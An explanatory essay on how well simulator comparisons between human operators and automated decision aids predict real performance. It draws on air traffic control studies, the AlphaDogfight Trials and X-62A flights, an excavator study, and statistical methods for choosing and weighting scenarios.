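# Comparing human and automated decisions in simulators: how far the results predict real operation

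## What the comparison is and what it is meant to show

A decision aid is automation that recommends a decision to an operator, or makes the decision itself while the operator supervises. Developers build these aids for air traffic controllers, pilots and nuclear control room crews, among others. Before an aid enters service, its developers often run a matched-scenario comparison, in which they give people and the automation the same simulated situations and compare their decisions. The results help people decide whether to deploy the aid, so it matters whether an advantage in the simulator holds in real operation.

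Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, ran a comparison of this kind at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where the task was to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Two aircraft are in conflict when their current courses will bring them within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Such a pair turned white on the screen between twelve and eight minutes before they would get that close, then yellow, then orange. A person at the workstation chose one of the two aircraft, worked out a new route or altitude with a planning tool, and sent the instruction by data link.

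The program, an algorithm by Heinz Erzberger of NASA, started from the same pair. It chose which aircraft to move and listed possible manoeuvres in order of preference, with turns first, then a climb, then a descent. It worked down the list, computing a path for each manoeuvre, until it found one that the aircraft could fly and that caused no new conflict.

Nine people took part: four retired controllers, four general aviation pilots and a student preparing for controller training. They worked half-hour runs at what was then the current traffic level, and at double and triple that level. In half of the runs they resolved conflicts by hand, and in the other half they could also call up the program's proposed resolution and accept, change or reject it. Homola then ran the program alone on the same traffic. The table gives the average number of separation violations per run.

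| Traffic | People by hand | People with the program's proposals | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the day | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

The figures for people come from sixteen runs in each cell, and those for the program alone from only two, because Homola assumed that it would behave identically every time. In the top row, people and the program differ by one violation. The difference is larger in the bottom row, where one of the retired controllers found handling triple traffic by hand so overwhelming that he or she abandoned both runs.

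Other comparisons follow much the same steps. The investigators choose scenarios, decide what each side may see and do, run both sides, and score the outcome. The score can be an expert's judgement rather than a count, and the human side can be a standard rather than a person running the same scenarios. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) compared programs with the standard that a trainee controller has to reach. They took their scenarios from the basic training course at NATS, the British air traffic control company, and held back the examination exercises as a hidden test. Each program controlled three half-hour simulations. An instructor watched, wrote a report on each run and graded several competencies on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then gave a verdict based on the reports as a whole.

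### Three claims in one result

A reader can take three claims from a table like Homola's. The narrowest is that the automation decided better in the simulator. The second is that it will decide better in service, and the third is that operators with it will decide better than operators without it. The second and third each require their own further inference.

Homola's results at triple traffic support the narrowest claim well. They don't establish performance in real operation, because the simulated conflict detector never made a mistake, Homola told the participants to trust it completely, and the study did not examine automation failures or their effect on people.

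Missed conflicts could reverse the simulator result in service. Suppose the detector misses one conflict in fifty. The lightest scenarios held about seven conflicts a run, so a program that acts only on the conflicts it receives would allow about 0.14 violations per run, compared with zero in the simulator. A controller who also scans the screen might catch the missed conflicts and stay at 0.06. If the same controller were given the program's proposals, relied on them and stopped scanning, neither would catch the missed conflicts. This is a case of automation bias (following automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself). The controller would then do worse with the aid than without it, even though the program's resolutions were as good as before. An automation surprise, in which the aid does something its operator did not expect, can have a similar effect.

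At double traffic, by contrast, people with the program's proposals had fewer violations than either people working by hand or the program alone. The comparison with the program alone is weak evidence because it rests on only two runs of the program. Still, the result is a reason not to predict how an operator and an aid will perform together from the performance of either one.

The gap between simulation and real operation is easiest to see when only one side of the comparison is simulated. *Validation of an Automated System for Arrival Traffic Management* (Windhorst, Lauderdale and colleagues, 2022) compares 54 flights that controllers brought into Newark on a clear morning in September 2019 with a simulation of the same arrivals handled by AutoResolver, a program built on Erzberger's algorithm. The simulation replayed the surrounding traffic from records. AutoResolver's flights took about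 two minutes longer on average but burned 346 pounds less fuel, largely because they stayed high for longer and flew more direct paths near the airport.

The program, however, had perfect predictions of where every aircraft would go, which the controllers did not have. Windhorst and colleagues also did not check in detail whether the simulated aircraft stayed safely apart, and they note that resolving any losses of separation could reduce the saving. An earlier flight test of automated arrivals at San Francisco, which they cite, also saved fuel, so a saving is believable, but the figure of 346 pounds was obtained under ideal conditions.

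### Kinds of aid

What the aid does determines which of the three claims matters most. The simplest aids raise an alert and leave the rest to the operator. Air traffic control is still roughly at that stage. According to Carvell and colleagues, the tools in use point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. An alert contains hardly any decision to compare with the operator's, so the useful test is whether operators do better with it than without it.

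Other aids recommend an action, as Erzberger's program did when Homola's participants called it up. Under supervised control, the automation acts and the operator oversees it. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulation in which the automation detected and resolved conflicts and alerted the controller only to the situations it had deferred. The quality of the automation's own decisions matters far more under this arrangement, though the controller must still handle the situations it defers. Some experiments cover several arrangements. In *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, controllers staffed five neighbouring sectors under four successive divisions of labour between people and automation.

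### Why simulators, and which kinds

The most obvious reason to use a simulator is safety. Windhorst and colleagues could not let an unproven program direct real airliners into Newark. Simulators can also create conditions that do not exist yet, such as the triple traffic in Homola's study, or that are too rare to wait for. In a nuclear control room simulator, an investigator can test one crew after another on a ruptured steam generator tube, which causes a leak between the reactor's cooling circuit and its steam circuit. Boring, Whaley and colleagues (2007), in *Capturing Control Room Simulator Data with the HERA Database*, add that reports of real events are a poor substitute, because people write them after something has gone wrong and do not record the routine successes that would provide a baseline.

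Repeatability matters most for a matched comparison. A controller can resolve a real conflict only once, and the traffic that follows depends on how they resolve it. A simulator can present the same two converging aircraft again to another person or to a program.

The simulators differ widely. A microworld is a simplified computer simulation of a work task, usually run with students in a laboratory. A full-scope simulator replicates a real cockpit or control room and is driven by a model of the whole aircraft or plant. Homola's set-up was between the two. It used displays adapted from the controllers' own and reduced the task to a single duty. Fast-time simulation runs faster than real time, which suits programs that need thousands of hours of practice. No person can take part at that speed, so the human decisions must come from another source. Windhorst and colleagues took theirs from records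 of real flights.

A digital twin is a simulation built from a particular real system's data and updated as new data arrive. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, built one for the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, using records of more than 20 million flights and a live feed. The twin simulates aircraft inside the sector under test and replays real ones outside it. It also varies climbs, descents and speeds at random within the range that the records show, partly because a program trained on noise-free simulation can learn the exact paths it has seen and then do badly in real traffic. The kinds of simulator overlap, since this twin can also run in fast time, at up to 200 times real speed in the simplest scenarios.

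### Validity and fidelity

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity. Internal validity concerns whether the thing being compared caused the difference between the two sides. Homola's delay figures are flawed in this respect because some participants began giving aircraft shorter routes, against instructions, which made the manual runs appear to save time at the lightest traffic level. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, places and situations; five of Homola's nine participants had never worked as controllers. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the real job. Homola's participants did not hand aircraft over to neighbouring sectors or talk to pilots, both of which take up much of a controller's attention.

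Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real equipment, the process and the demands on the operator. Physical fidelity covers the look, layout and movement of the equipment. Psychological fidelity covers the demands of the work, such as attention, judgement and stress. Greater physical fidelity does not guarantee better results. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2015), in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*, cite a simulator experiment in which people drove better with 60 to 70 per cent of the sideways motion reproduced than with all of it. Boring and colleagues likewise think that differences in the look of a control room matter little if it works in the same way as the crew's own. Psychological fidelity is harder to achieve. Short runs leave little time for fatigue to build up, sudden emotional stress is largely absent, and operators tend to respond faster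 than they do at work.

The most useful distinction for carrying a result from simulator to service is between absolute and relative validity, and it comes from research on driving. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the road, and relative validity if it gives the same ordering or direction of effect but not the same values. In *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, Blaauw (1982) had experienced and inexperienced drivers perform the same tasks in a simulator at the Dutch research institute TNO and in an instrumented car on a straight road. He found both kinds of validity for control of speed and distance, but only relative validity for steering, since drivers in the fixed simulator could not feel the car drift sideways. In *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, a progress report on the same simulator, Blaauw, Van der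 Horst and Godthelp had found that steering lacked even relative validity.

Some later researchers, including Klüver and colleagues, define relative validity more strictly, requiring the differences between conditions to be equal in size as well as in direction. Studies find relative validity much more often than absolute validity under either definition. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, tabulate sixteen studies of speed in simulators. Eleven showed relative validity, and only one showed absolute validity without qualification.

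### Why the right order for two designs may be the wrong order for person and machine

Relative validity is often enough for a designer choosing between two versions of an aid. If the same controllers try both versions in the same simulator, the simulator probably affects their performance to about the same degree each time, so the better version still scores higher. This assumption needs checking even when the aim is only to compare two designs. Chamberlain, Chartrand and colleagues report a pair of NASA experiments on two designs for keeping aircraft apart, one ground-based and one in the cockpit. The traffic was the same, but controllers tested the ground-based design at one research centre and pilots tested the airborne design at another, so the people and the simulators changed along with the design.

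Between a person and a program the assumption has little to support it. Treat each score in the simulator as the score in service plus a distortion. Then:

simulated gap = real gap + (distortion of the person's score − distortion of the program's score)

If the two distortions are equal, they cancel. If they favor the worse performer by more than the real gap, the order reverses. Suppose that in service controllers fail to resolve 4 conflicts in every thousand and a program fails to resolve 6. In the simulator, unfamiliar equipment adds 3 failures for the controllers, while clean data remove 4 for the program. The simulator then shows 7 failures for the controllers and 2 for the program, so the program wrongly appears better. A second version of the program, with 8 failures in service and the same benefit from clean data, would show 4. The simulator would rank the two versions correctly but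 wrongly place both above the controllers.

Homola's study shows both kinds of distortion. Faultless detection helped both the program and the people, but in service controllers can fall back on their own scanning. The people also did worse than controllers do at work. Working by hand at the lightest traffic level, they had one violation in nine hours of operation, and Homola warns that the real system is much safer than that.

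A simulator can distort some people's driving more than others'. In Blaauw's study, experienced and inexperienced drivers differed more in the simulator than on the road. Klüver and colleagues cite a study by Reed and Green in which, in the simulator, drivers over 60 kept their lane less steadily than drivers in their twenties, but age made no difference on the road. A driver and a program have far less in common than two drivers, so a simulator may distort their results even more unequally.

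Researchers could measure the distortion on each side against field data, meaning records of what operators and automation did in real operation, but an automated aid that has not yet entered service has no such records. Knapper and colleagues point out that, strictly, each simulator would need its own validation for each task, which would remove most of the reasons for having a simulator. Without that validation, much depends on the size of the gap between the human and automated results. In Homola's comparison, even a slight difference in distortion would erase the program's lead at the traffic level of the day. Its lead at triple that level, 3.50 violations against 28.19, could remain despite a large difference, but nobody has field data on controllers at triple traffic from which to estimate that difference.

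## Giving the operator and the automation the same problem

An operator and a program can face the same simulated situation but have different problems to solve. If the program receives the exact positions of two aircraft and a controller has to judge them from a screen, the program has the easier problem, and its higher score may have little to do with better decisions. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Firestone's 2020 distinction between performance, the score on a task, and competence, the ability behind it. A competent operator can still perform badly if the keyboard is awkward to use.

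A fair comparison gives the operator and the automation the same information, time, available actions, goals, practice on the simulator and consequences for error. Information often differs because a simulator computes the exact state of everything in it, and its builders can pass that state directly to the program. People have to find the same facts on displays and put them together, which usually puts them at a disadvantage. They have an advantage when the program receives only part of what they can see and hear, such as instrument readings without the crew's conversation.

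The time limit can change whether people or a program do better. *PaperBench* (2025) compared people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning with o1, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, on reproducing the same published AI research papers. The model led in the early hours, but the people overtook it after 24 hours. Many control tasks have deadlines of seconds or minutes, which tends to favour the program.

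Differences in the available actions favour the program when it sends commands directly while people work through a keyboard or an unfamiliar menu. But people have the advantage if they can improvise and the program can choose only from a fixed list of manoeuvres. Organisers may also drop some tasks, as they did in the programs' version of the British controllers' examination, and the results then don't reflect either side's skill at those tasks.

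Developers build a program to do well on a stated measure, whereas people pursue the goals of their job whatever the instructions are. This usually lowers people's scores, but it can raise them, as the unauthorised shorter routes did in Homola's study.

Practice is often unequal too. A program may have trained on the test simulator for the equivalent of decades, while an operator has years on real equipment and perhaps an hour on the simulator. But developers often freeze a program before the test, while people keep learning during it.

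Finally, mistakes in a simulator can't kill anyone. Some people will therefore take risks there that they would refuse at work, which may raise their scores, while others will stay cautious and lose points for it. A program avoids danger only as far as its rules or training penalise it, so it gains an advantage whenever the scoring leaves out risk.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ended a series of competitions between air combat programs with a match against a human pilot. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who ran the event at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams had entered programs that flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought five dogfights against a graduate of the US Air Force's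 F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, known only by his call sign, Banger. The fights started from neutral positions at various altitudes, and the program won all five.

The result did not depend on the design of one program. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that their program, Lockheed Martin's second-placed entry, also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0.

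Pope and colleagues also list the data the simulator gave each program. For the program's own aircraft, the data included position, velocity, acceleration, attitude, fuel, thrust and remaining health. For the opponent, the data were position, velocity, attitude, rate of rotation and health. The data had no sensor noise, and the opponent could not go out of view.

The organisers tried to give the pilot the same information as the program. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that added the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed to the usual flight instruments, along with an enlarged outline of the opponent's aircraft. Current and former pilots had helped choose what the display showed and how. This made the available information nearly equal, but Banger had to read the display while flying, whereas the program received every value at each step.

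The scoring rewarded exact aim. Neither side had a gun to fire. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its opponent's nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

The rate was 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. A fraction of a second of accurate pointing during a head-on pass therefore counted immediately, because the simulation required no trigger pull and did not track bullets to the target. Heron's program won most of its fights against Banger this way, on the first pass.

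Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the match, describes two training rules that the simulation left out. In real practice fights, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot from an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on shots. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, said that both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Both sides were formally free to do so, but Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, said that years of obeying the rules had left him uncomfortable with flying so close or taking such shots.

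The danger behind the training rules would remain in war, even though the rules themselves would not apply. An air force could reasonably argue that ignoring the rules made the program better suited to the real task, but that argument does not extend to ignoring the danger. Pope and colleagues write that an aircraft in the simulation lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, and they mention no loss for a collision. Two of the three sets of manoeuvres that their own program learned were trained with no penalty for coming too close to the other aircraft. A pilot who hangs back from a head-on pass at fighter speed is allowing for the risk of a collision, which was not part of the scoring.

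Some of the inequalities helped the pilot, Banger. The Next Web (2020) reports that he pulled up to 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, but he was sitting in a chair and felt none of it. He could also learn between fights, whereas the program did not change. In the fifth fight he took the program down towards the minimum altitude, because Heron's earlier programs had hit that limit in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had corrected the fault by then, and Banger lost, though he lasted longer than in the earlier fights.

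The program had a large advantage in practice. Heron trained it for about five weeks on billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other programs, using the same physics and scoring as the final. The match is good evidence that such a program can beat an expert at this game, but DeMay and colleagues themselves call the program's perfect state information unrealistic.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA followed the trials with flights on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. The programs first needed training in the safety rules that the simulator had omitted, which the 2020 program had not received (The Washington Times, 2024). According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team developed ways to train and test programs on staying within the aircraft's limits, avoiding the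 ground and other aircraft, obeying combat training rules and keeping a clear line of fire.

The first flights, against simulated opponents, took place in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts twelve that month, including some for its own longer-range combat programme. DARPA had planned to start with small-scale aircraft but says that skipping that stage saved a year or more (DARPA, 2023). DefenseScoop reported at the time that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the programme's manager, described no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

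By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. An official told Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that engineers could load changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions of a program in the air. These revisions weaken the link between the flights and the simulator result, because Banger lost to one fixed version of a program, and the software that flew three years later had different rules and a lot of different code.

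In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, starting with defensive set-ups and building up to nose-to-nose ones. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over, and officials reported no violations of the training rules.

Officials withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons", and Hefron said that the purpose had been to show that such programs could be tested safely. Less official statements suggest that the programs won more often than they lost. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said after a DARPA briefing in late 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI, the company that bought Heron, said his firm won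 99.9 per cent of engagements, but did not say against whom or whether they took place in the air. None of these statements gives the conditions of the fights, so they cannot show how much of the 5–0 result carried over.

Kendall attributed the AI's advantage to speed, saying that a pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and the AI a microsecond. Speed may matter in real flight, but it is a doubtful explanation of the 2020 match, where smooth aim and exact data probably counted for more. Heron's program adjusted its controls only about ten times a second, and its developers thought that many of the rivals it beat did so fifty times a second.

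The program kept its advantage in information during the real flights. Hefron told The War Zone that engineers fitted pods to both aircraft so that the F-16 could transmit its position and movement to the X-62A, which passed them to the program. These data were noisier than a simulator's, but an enemy would never send them, and the X-62A had no sensors that could follow an opponent all the way round a close fight. Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the test pilot school, said that the team still found many deviations from the simulation. Because the program had such good information, those deviations must have come largely from something other than poor sensing, such as the way the real aircraft responded.

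*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an experimental test pilot, reports that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The sensor limitation changed in April 2026. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an AI program used an infrared sensor on the X-62A to track a live T-38 jet and steer into position to intercept it, 27 times in eight flights. The company gives neither the number of attempts nor a human result on the same task, and an intercept is a simpler problem than a dogfight. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) adds that a parallel series tested stronger safety rules and that the next step is to fit a radar.

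Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes the company's work with students at the test pilot school on software that monitors how closely a program's behaviour in flight reproduces its behaviour in simulation. This is a modest development, but it may be the more useful one for anyone who wants to rely on simulators. It directly measures how much simulation distorts the program's behaviour, and the same comparison would be needed for pilots.

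### The excavator study

The same problems arise in excavation. In *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator*, Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo (2025) trained a controller in simulation to scoop up a large rock with a 66-tonne excavator and carry it to a target. Two people then tried the same task ten times each, and one succeeded eight times and the other four. The controller succeeded nine times in ten under the same conditions, eight with rocks of unfamiliar shape and seven in sand instead of soil. Molaei and colleagues call its success rate comparable to that of the participants, which is fair, since it beat the better participant by only one trial.

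The controller and the participants had different information. The controller received the exact position of the rock's centre of mass and the forces in the machine's joints. The participants saw a flat picture of the scene, which showed the target area but not the centre of mass. A trial counted as a success only if the centre of mass came within 20 centimetres of the target both horizontally and vertically.

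Molaei and colleagues point out that the controller and the participants also had different objectives. Training rewarded the controller for bringing the rock to the target and penalised it for using energy, moving jerkily and tilting the cab, while the participants followed their own idea of a good job. The participants also used a keyboard and felt no vibration or resistance, which helps to explain why they tended to drive each joint either at full speed or not at all. Each participant had 100 practice trials, whereas the controller trained for 15 million time steps, or at least 30,000 attempts of up to 500 steps each.

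Nearly all of this would change on a building site, mostly in the operator's favour. A person in the cab would have depth perception, proper levers and the feel of the machine. The controller would have to locate the rock with cameras, and the machine would respond to its commands with delays that the simulation left out. Molaei and colleagues expect the controller to need further training on real data.

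### Equal inputs or the inputs of service

The obvious way to make the test fairer is to give the operator and the automation the same inputs. Molaei and colleagues could have marked the centre of mass on the participants' screen or made the controller work from a camera image. DARPA's organisers took the first approach with Banger's headset. That approach gives people information that no operator has at work, and the second can be just as artificial. If an aircraft will carry an infrared sensor that feeds its program directly, removing the sensor from the test takes away an advantage that the program would have in service.

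Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, conclude from contests between people and AI in games that no completely fair comparison exists. For a decision aid the difficulty is less severe, because the purpose of the comparison can settle which inequalities to remove. Suppose that controllers and a program each handle 100 conflicts twice, once with exact aircraft positions and once with ordinary radar tracks, and resolve the following numbers:

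| | Exact positions | Radar tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 93 | 90 |
| Program | 96 | 85 |

Both sides have the same information within each column, but the program wins with exact positions and the controllers win with radar, so "equal information" does not identify a single test. If the program will receive exact positions in service while controllers keep their radar displays, the relevant comparison is the program's 96 against the controllers' 90, which is unequal but realistic. If the program will receive radar tracks, the comparison is 85 against 90, and its win with exact positions is irrelevant to the decision to deploy it.

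A simulator comparison can show that the automation made better decisions only if the operator and the automation faced the same problem. Both must have the same information in a form they can use, the same time and range of actions, the same goal, and enough practice for their scores to have levelled off. Otherwise, one side might score higher because of the display or the keyboard rather than better decisions.

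To support a claim that the automation will decide better in real operation, a simulator test has to give each side what it will have there. The program should get data from its actual sensors, with their noise, gaps and delays, and the operators should have their own equipment and the experience they have in the job. Both sides must still have the same goals, and these must match the goals of real operation, so that a maneuver that nearly causes a collision loses points even if it wins the fight.

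When a study tests whether operators decide better with an aid than without it, giving the operator and the automation the same problem hardly matters, because the study compares two groups of operators, or the same operators with and without the aid. Their conditions should be identical apart from the aid. The aid should run on data of the quality it will get in service, because operators who practise with an unrealistically accurate aid may learn to trust it too much.

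## Which scenarios to run and how many

Even if the operator and the automation face the same scenarios, the result depends on which scenarios the investigators choose. A set full of thunderstorms and radio failures favours the side that handles those well, while a week of ordinary traffic may contain neither. The number of scenarios matters too, because a program that fails once in ten thousand decisions will probably show no failures in a hundred.

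### Where the scenarios come from

The simplest source of scenarios is the record of past operations. Pepper and colleagues' digital twin of the London airspace can replay traffic from an archive that begins in 2016, so a random sample of days contains routine situations about as often as controllers meet them. Unusual situations are scarcer. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the evidence that would show the twin is accurate enough for its purpose, would exclude emergency, military and police flights from the twin's data.

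Records also contain only the situations that controllers allowed to develop. If a controller in a neighbouring sector separated two aircraft ten minutes early, the replay contains no conflict for the program to solve. Replayed aircraft outside the sector under test don't react to what the program does inside it, so a program that hands over its traffic late or at awkward heights may cause no visible trouble in neighbouring sectors.

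Expert design fills some of these gaps. The training specialists at NATS who wrote the exercises that Pepper and colleagues copied into the twin can put a radio failure into any half-hour. But specialists know what trainees find hard, and a program may go wrong somewhere else. Keane and colleagues mention that the records commonly mislabel an instruction to descend when ready as an instruction to descend now. The controller who gave the instruction knows which it was, but a program that reads the record gets the wrong one. An examiner would be unlikely to think of testing for this.

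Random generation can produce any number of scenarios. The twin's generator varies traffic density, conflict geometry and weather, and stores a random seed so that other researchers can reproduce each scenario. However, the programmer chooses how often each condition occurs. A generator that draws weather and traffic separately will seldom produce a storm that forces a whole sector's traffic into one corridor. Collision avoidance researchers reduce this problem with encounter models, which are statistical models of how aircraft meet, fitted to radar records.

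Since 2025 the same group has also used large language models to write scenarios. In *AirTrafficGen* (2025), Gould, De Ath and colleagues report that several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could produce busy and realistic traffic from a written request. According to Keane and colleagues, the software reduces the sector to a grid with points 20 nautical miles apart, then prompts the model for a given number of aircraft, routes and interactions (situations in which a controller has to act). Automatic checks find mistakes and return them to the model for correction. After these corrections, GPT-5 passed every benchmark for traffic without interactions, in scenarios with up to 30 aircraft.

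Traffic without interactions is the easy case, but it gives a controller little to decide. For more complicated requests, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path, Keane and colleagues propose that controllers judge the results. They also point out that matching the request is not enough, because the requests themselves must produce realistic traffic. They suggest testing this by comparing the number of routes, the handovers between sectors and the complexity of the traffic with those of real days or sectors held back for the purpose. Newer models will probably follow instructions better, but even if they do so perfectly, someone will still have to specify how often storms occur.

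Testers can also have software search for failures, for example by shifting two aircraft slightly after each run in whichever direction brought them closer together. A good search can find faults faster than random sampling. Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of situations in service, but 5 per cent of the scenarios from a search expose it. After 100 runs, a random sample from service has a 37 per cent chance of having missed the fault, compared with less than 1 per cent for the search. However, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show for self-driving cars that directed testing can do worse than random sampling if most of its runs cover situations where the fault never appears.

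A more serious defect for a matched-scenario comparison is that a search normally runs against only one side. Only the program can go through thousands of trial runs, so the search finds its weaknesses and not the operators'. If investigators then give both sides fifty scenarios chosen because the program failed them, the program scores zero and the operators can't do worse. The failures may also be very rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

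### From the test set to service

Investigators can correct a test set that has the wrong mixture if they know the operational profile, meaning the frequencies with which different situations arise in service. They sort the situations into classes, measure performance in each class separately and weight the results:

expected performance in service = sum over all classes of (frequency of the class in service × performance in that class)

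The table uses an invented test set in which half the scenarios are routine and half are abnormal, though 99 per cent of situations in the job are routine. Its last row counts each routine failure as 1 and each abnormal failure as 100.

| | Automation | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in routine situations | 99.9% | 99% |
| Success in abnormal situations | 70% | 90% |
| Success on the test set | 84.95% | 94.5% |
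| Success weighted by frequency in service | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Cost of failures in 10,000 service situations | 3,010 | 1,099 |

The operators do better on the test set because half of its situations are abnormal, whereas only 1% of situations in the job are. When the results are weighted by frequency, the automation does better, with about 40 failures in 10,000 situations against the operators' 109. But 30 of the automation's failures are in abnormal situations, compared with 10 of the operators'. If an abnormal failure is 100 times as serious as a routine one, the operators again do better, as they would at any ratio above about 4.5.

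All three rankings come from the same four measurements, so a report that gives only the overall score on the test set leaves out the measurements a reader needs. The profile can be fairly rough. If all failures are equally serious, the automation in this example ranks first as long as abnormal situations make up less than about 4.3 per cent of service, so an estimate of 1 per cent could be too low by a factor of four without changing the ranking.

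Weighting by the consequences of failure also requires a record of each failure's type. A conflict detector can miss a real conflict or raise a needless alert, and a log that records both only as "failure" doesn't distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the equivalent problem in a car's safety monitor, which can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake. They found that logs without the type of failure can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

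The reweighting formula rests on two assumptions. One is that the classes cover everything that happens in service. In the example, the automation leads by 0.7 percentage points after weighting. That lead would disappear if about 0.7 per cent of real situations belonged to a class nobody had thought of, and the automation always failed in those situations while the operators always coped. A missing class is more likely to overstate the automation's performance than the operators', because people can improvise.

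The other assumption is that behaviour within a class is the same in service as in the test. This can fail because the simulator is unrealistic or because the mix of situations within the class is different in service. Suppose the automation's 70 per cent in abnormal situations is the average of 95 per cent in storms and 45 per cent in radio failures, which the designers tested equally often. If nine in ten abnormal situations in service are storms, the correct figure is 90 per cent, the same as the operators'. Finer classes help, but each needs its own runs and an estimate of how often it occurs in service.

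Scenario frequencies also change over time. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks as causes. In air traffic control, the aid itself could change the profile if managers respond by scheduling more flights. When Keane and colleagues described the London twin, its model of aircraft movements had been trained on data from July to September 2019, which provide little information about winter winds.

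The number of runs should differ between classes. Detecting the difference between 99.9 and 99 per cent success in routine situations takes about 1,000 independent runs per side, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference. Detecting the difference between 70 and 90 per cent in abnormal situations takes about 60 per side. Simulator studies with people seldom have time for 1,000 routine runs, and in this example the routine runs gave the automation its lead after weighting.

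### Paired results and repeated crews

Because both sides face the same scenarios, investigators can compare them scenario by scenario, which usually requires fewer runs. Suppose a program and a group of operators handle the same 100 scenarios. Both succeed in 80 and both fail in 8. In the other 12, the program alone succeeds in 10 and the operators alone succeed in 2.

McNemar's test uses only those 12. If neither side were better, each of the 12 would be equally likely to favor either side, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 possible sequences, of which 79 contain ten or more heads and 79 contain ten or more tails. The exact p value is therefore 158/4,096, or about 0.04. A standard test that ignored the pairing and compared 90 successes with 82 would give about 0.10, because it would treat differences in difficulty between scenarios as random noise.

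The p value applies only to the test scenarios, not to real operation. If the program's ten wins were all in routine traffic and the operators' two were both in engine failures, the investigators would still have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs in operation and how serious a wrong decision would be, and the operators could then come out ahead.

McNemar's test also assumes that the scenarios are independent of one another, and runs by the same crew are not. A crew that misreads a display in one scenario will probably misread it in the next, and crews also learn and tire. If five crews ran 20 scenarios each, a single crew with a bad habit could account for most of the operators' ten losses. A common approximation shows how much information is left:

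effective number of runs = actual runs / (1 + (runs per crew − 1) × correlation between runs by the same crew)

If runs by the same crew have a correlation of 0.2, 100 runs by five crews give about as much information as 21 independent runs. Twenty crews running five scenarios each would give as much as about 56, so it is better to recruit more crews than to keep the same ones longer. The safest analysis calculates one overall difference for each crew and treats the crews as the sample. This standard is demanding. Even if all five crews did worse than the program, a sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, would give a p value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Homola's sixteen runs in each cell came from nine people, so they also gave less information than sixteen independent runs.

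Repeating a program's runs can be even less informative. If the program always does the same thing in the same scenario, a second run adds nothing. Even with the London twin's random variation, a hundred versions of one crossing conflict provide little evidence of how the program would handle any other kind of conflict.

### When failures are rare

A safe system may not fail at all during the test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 5 per cent when p is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

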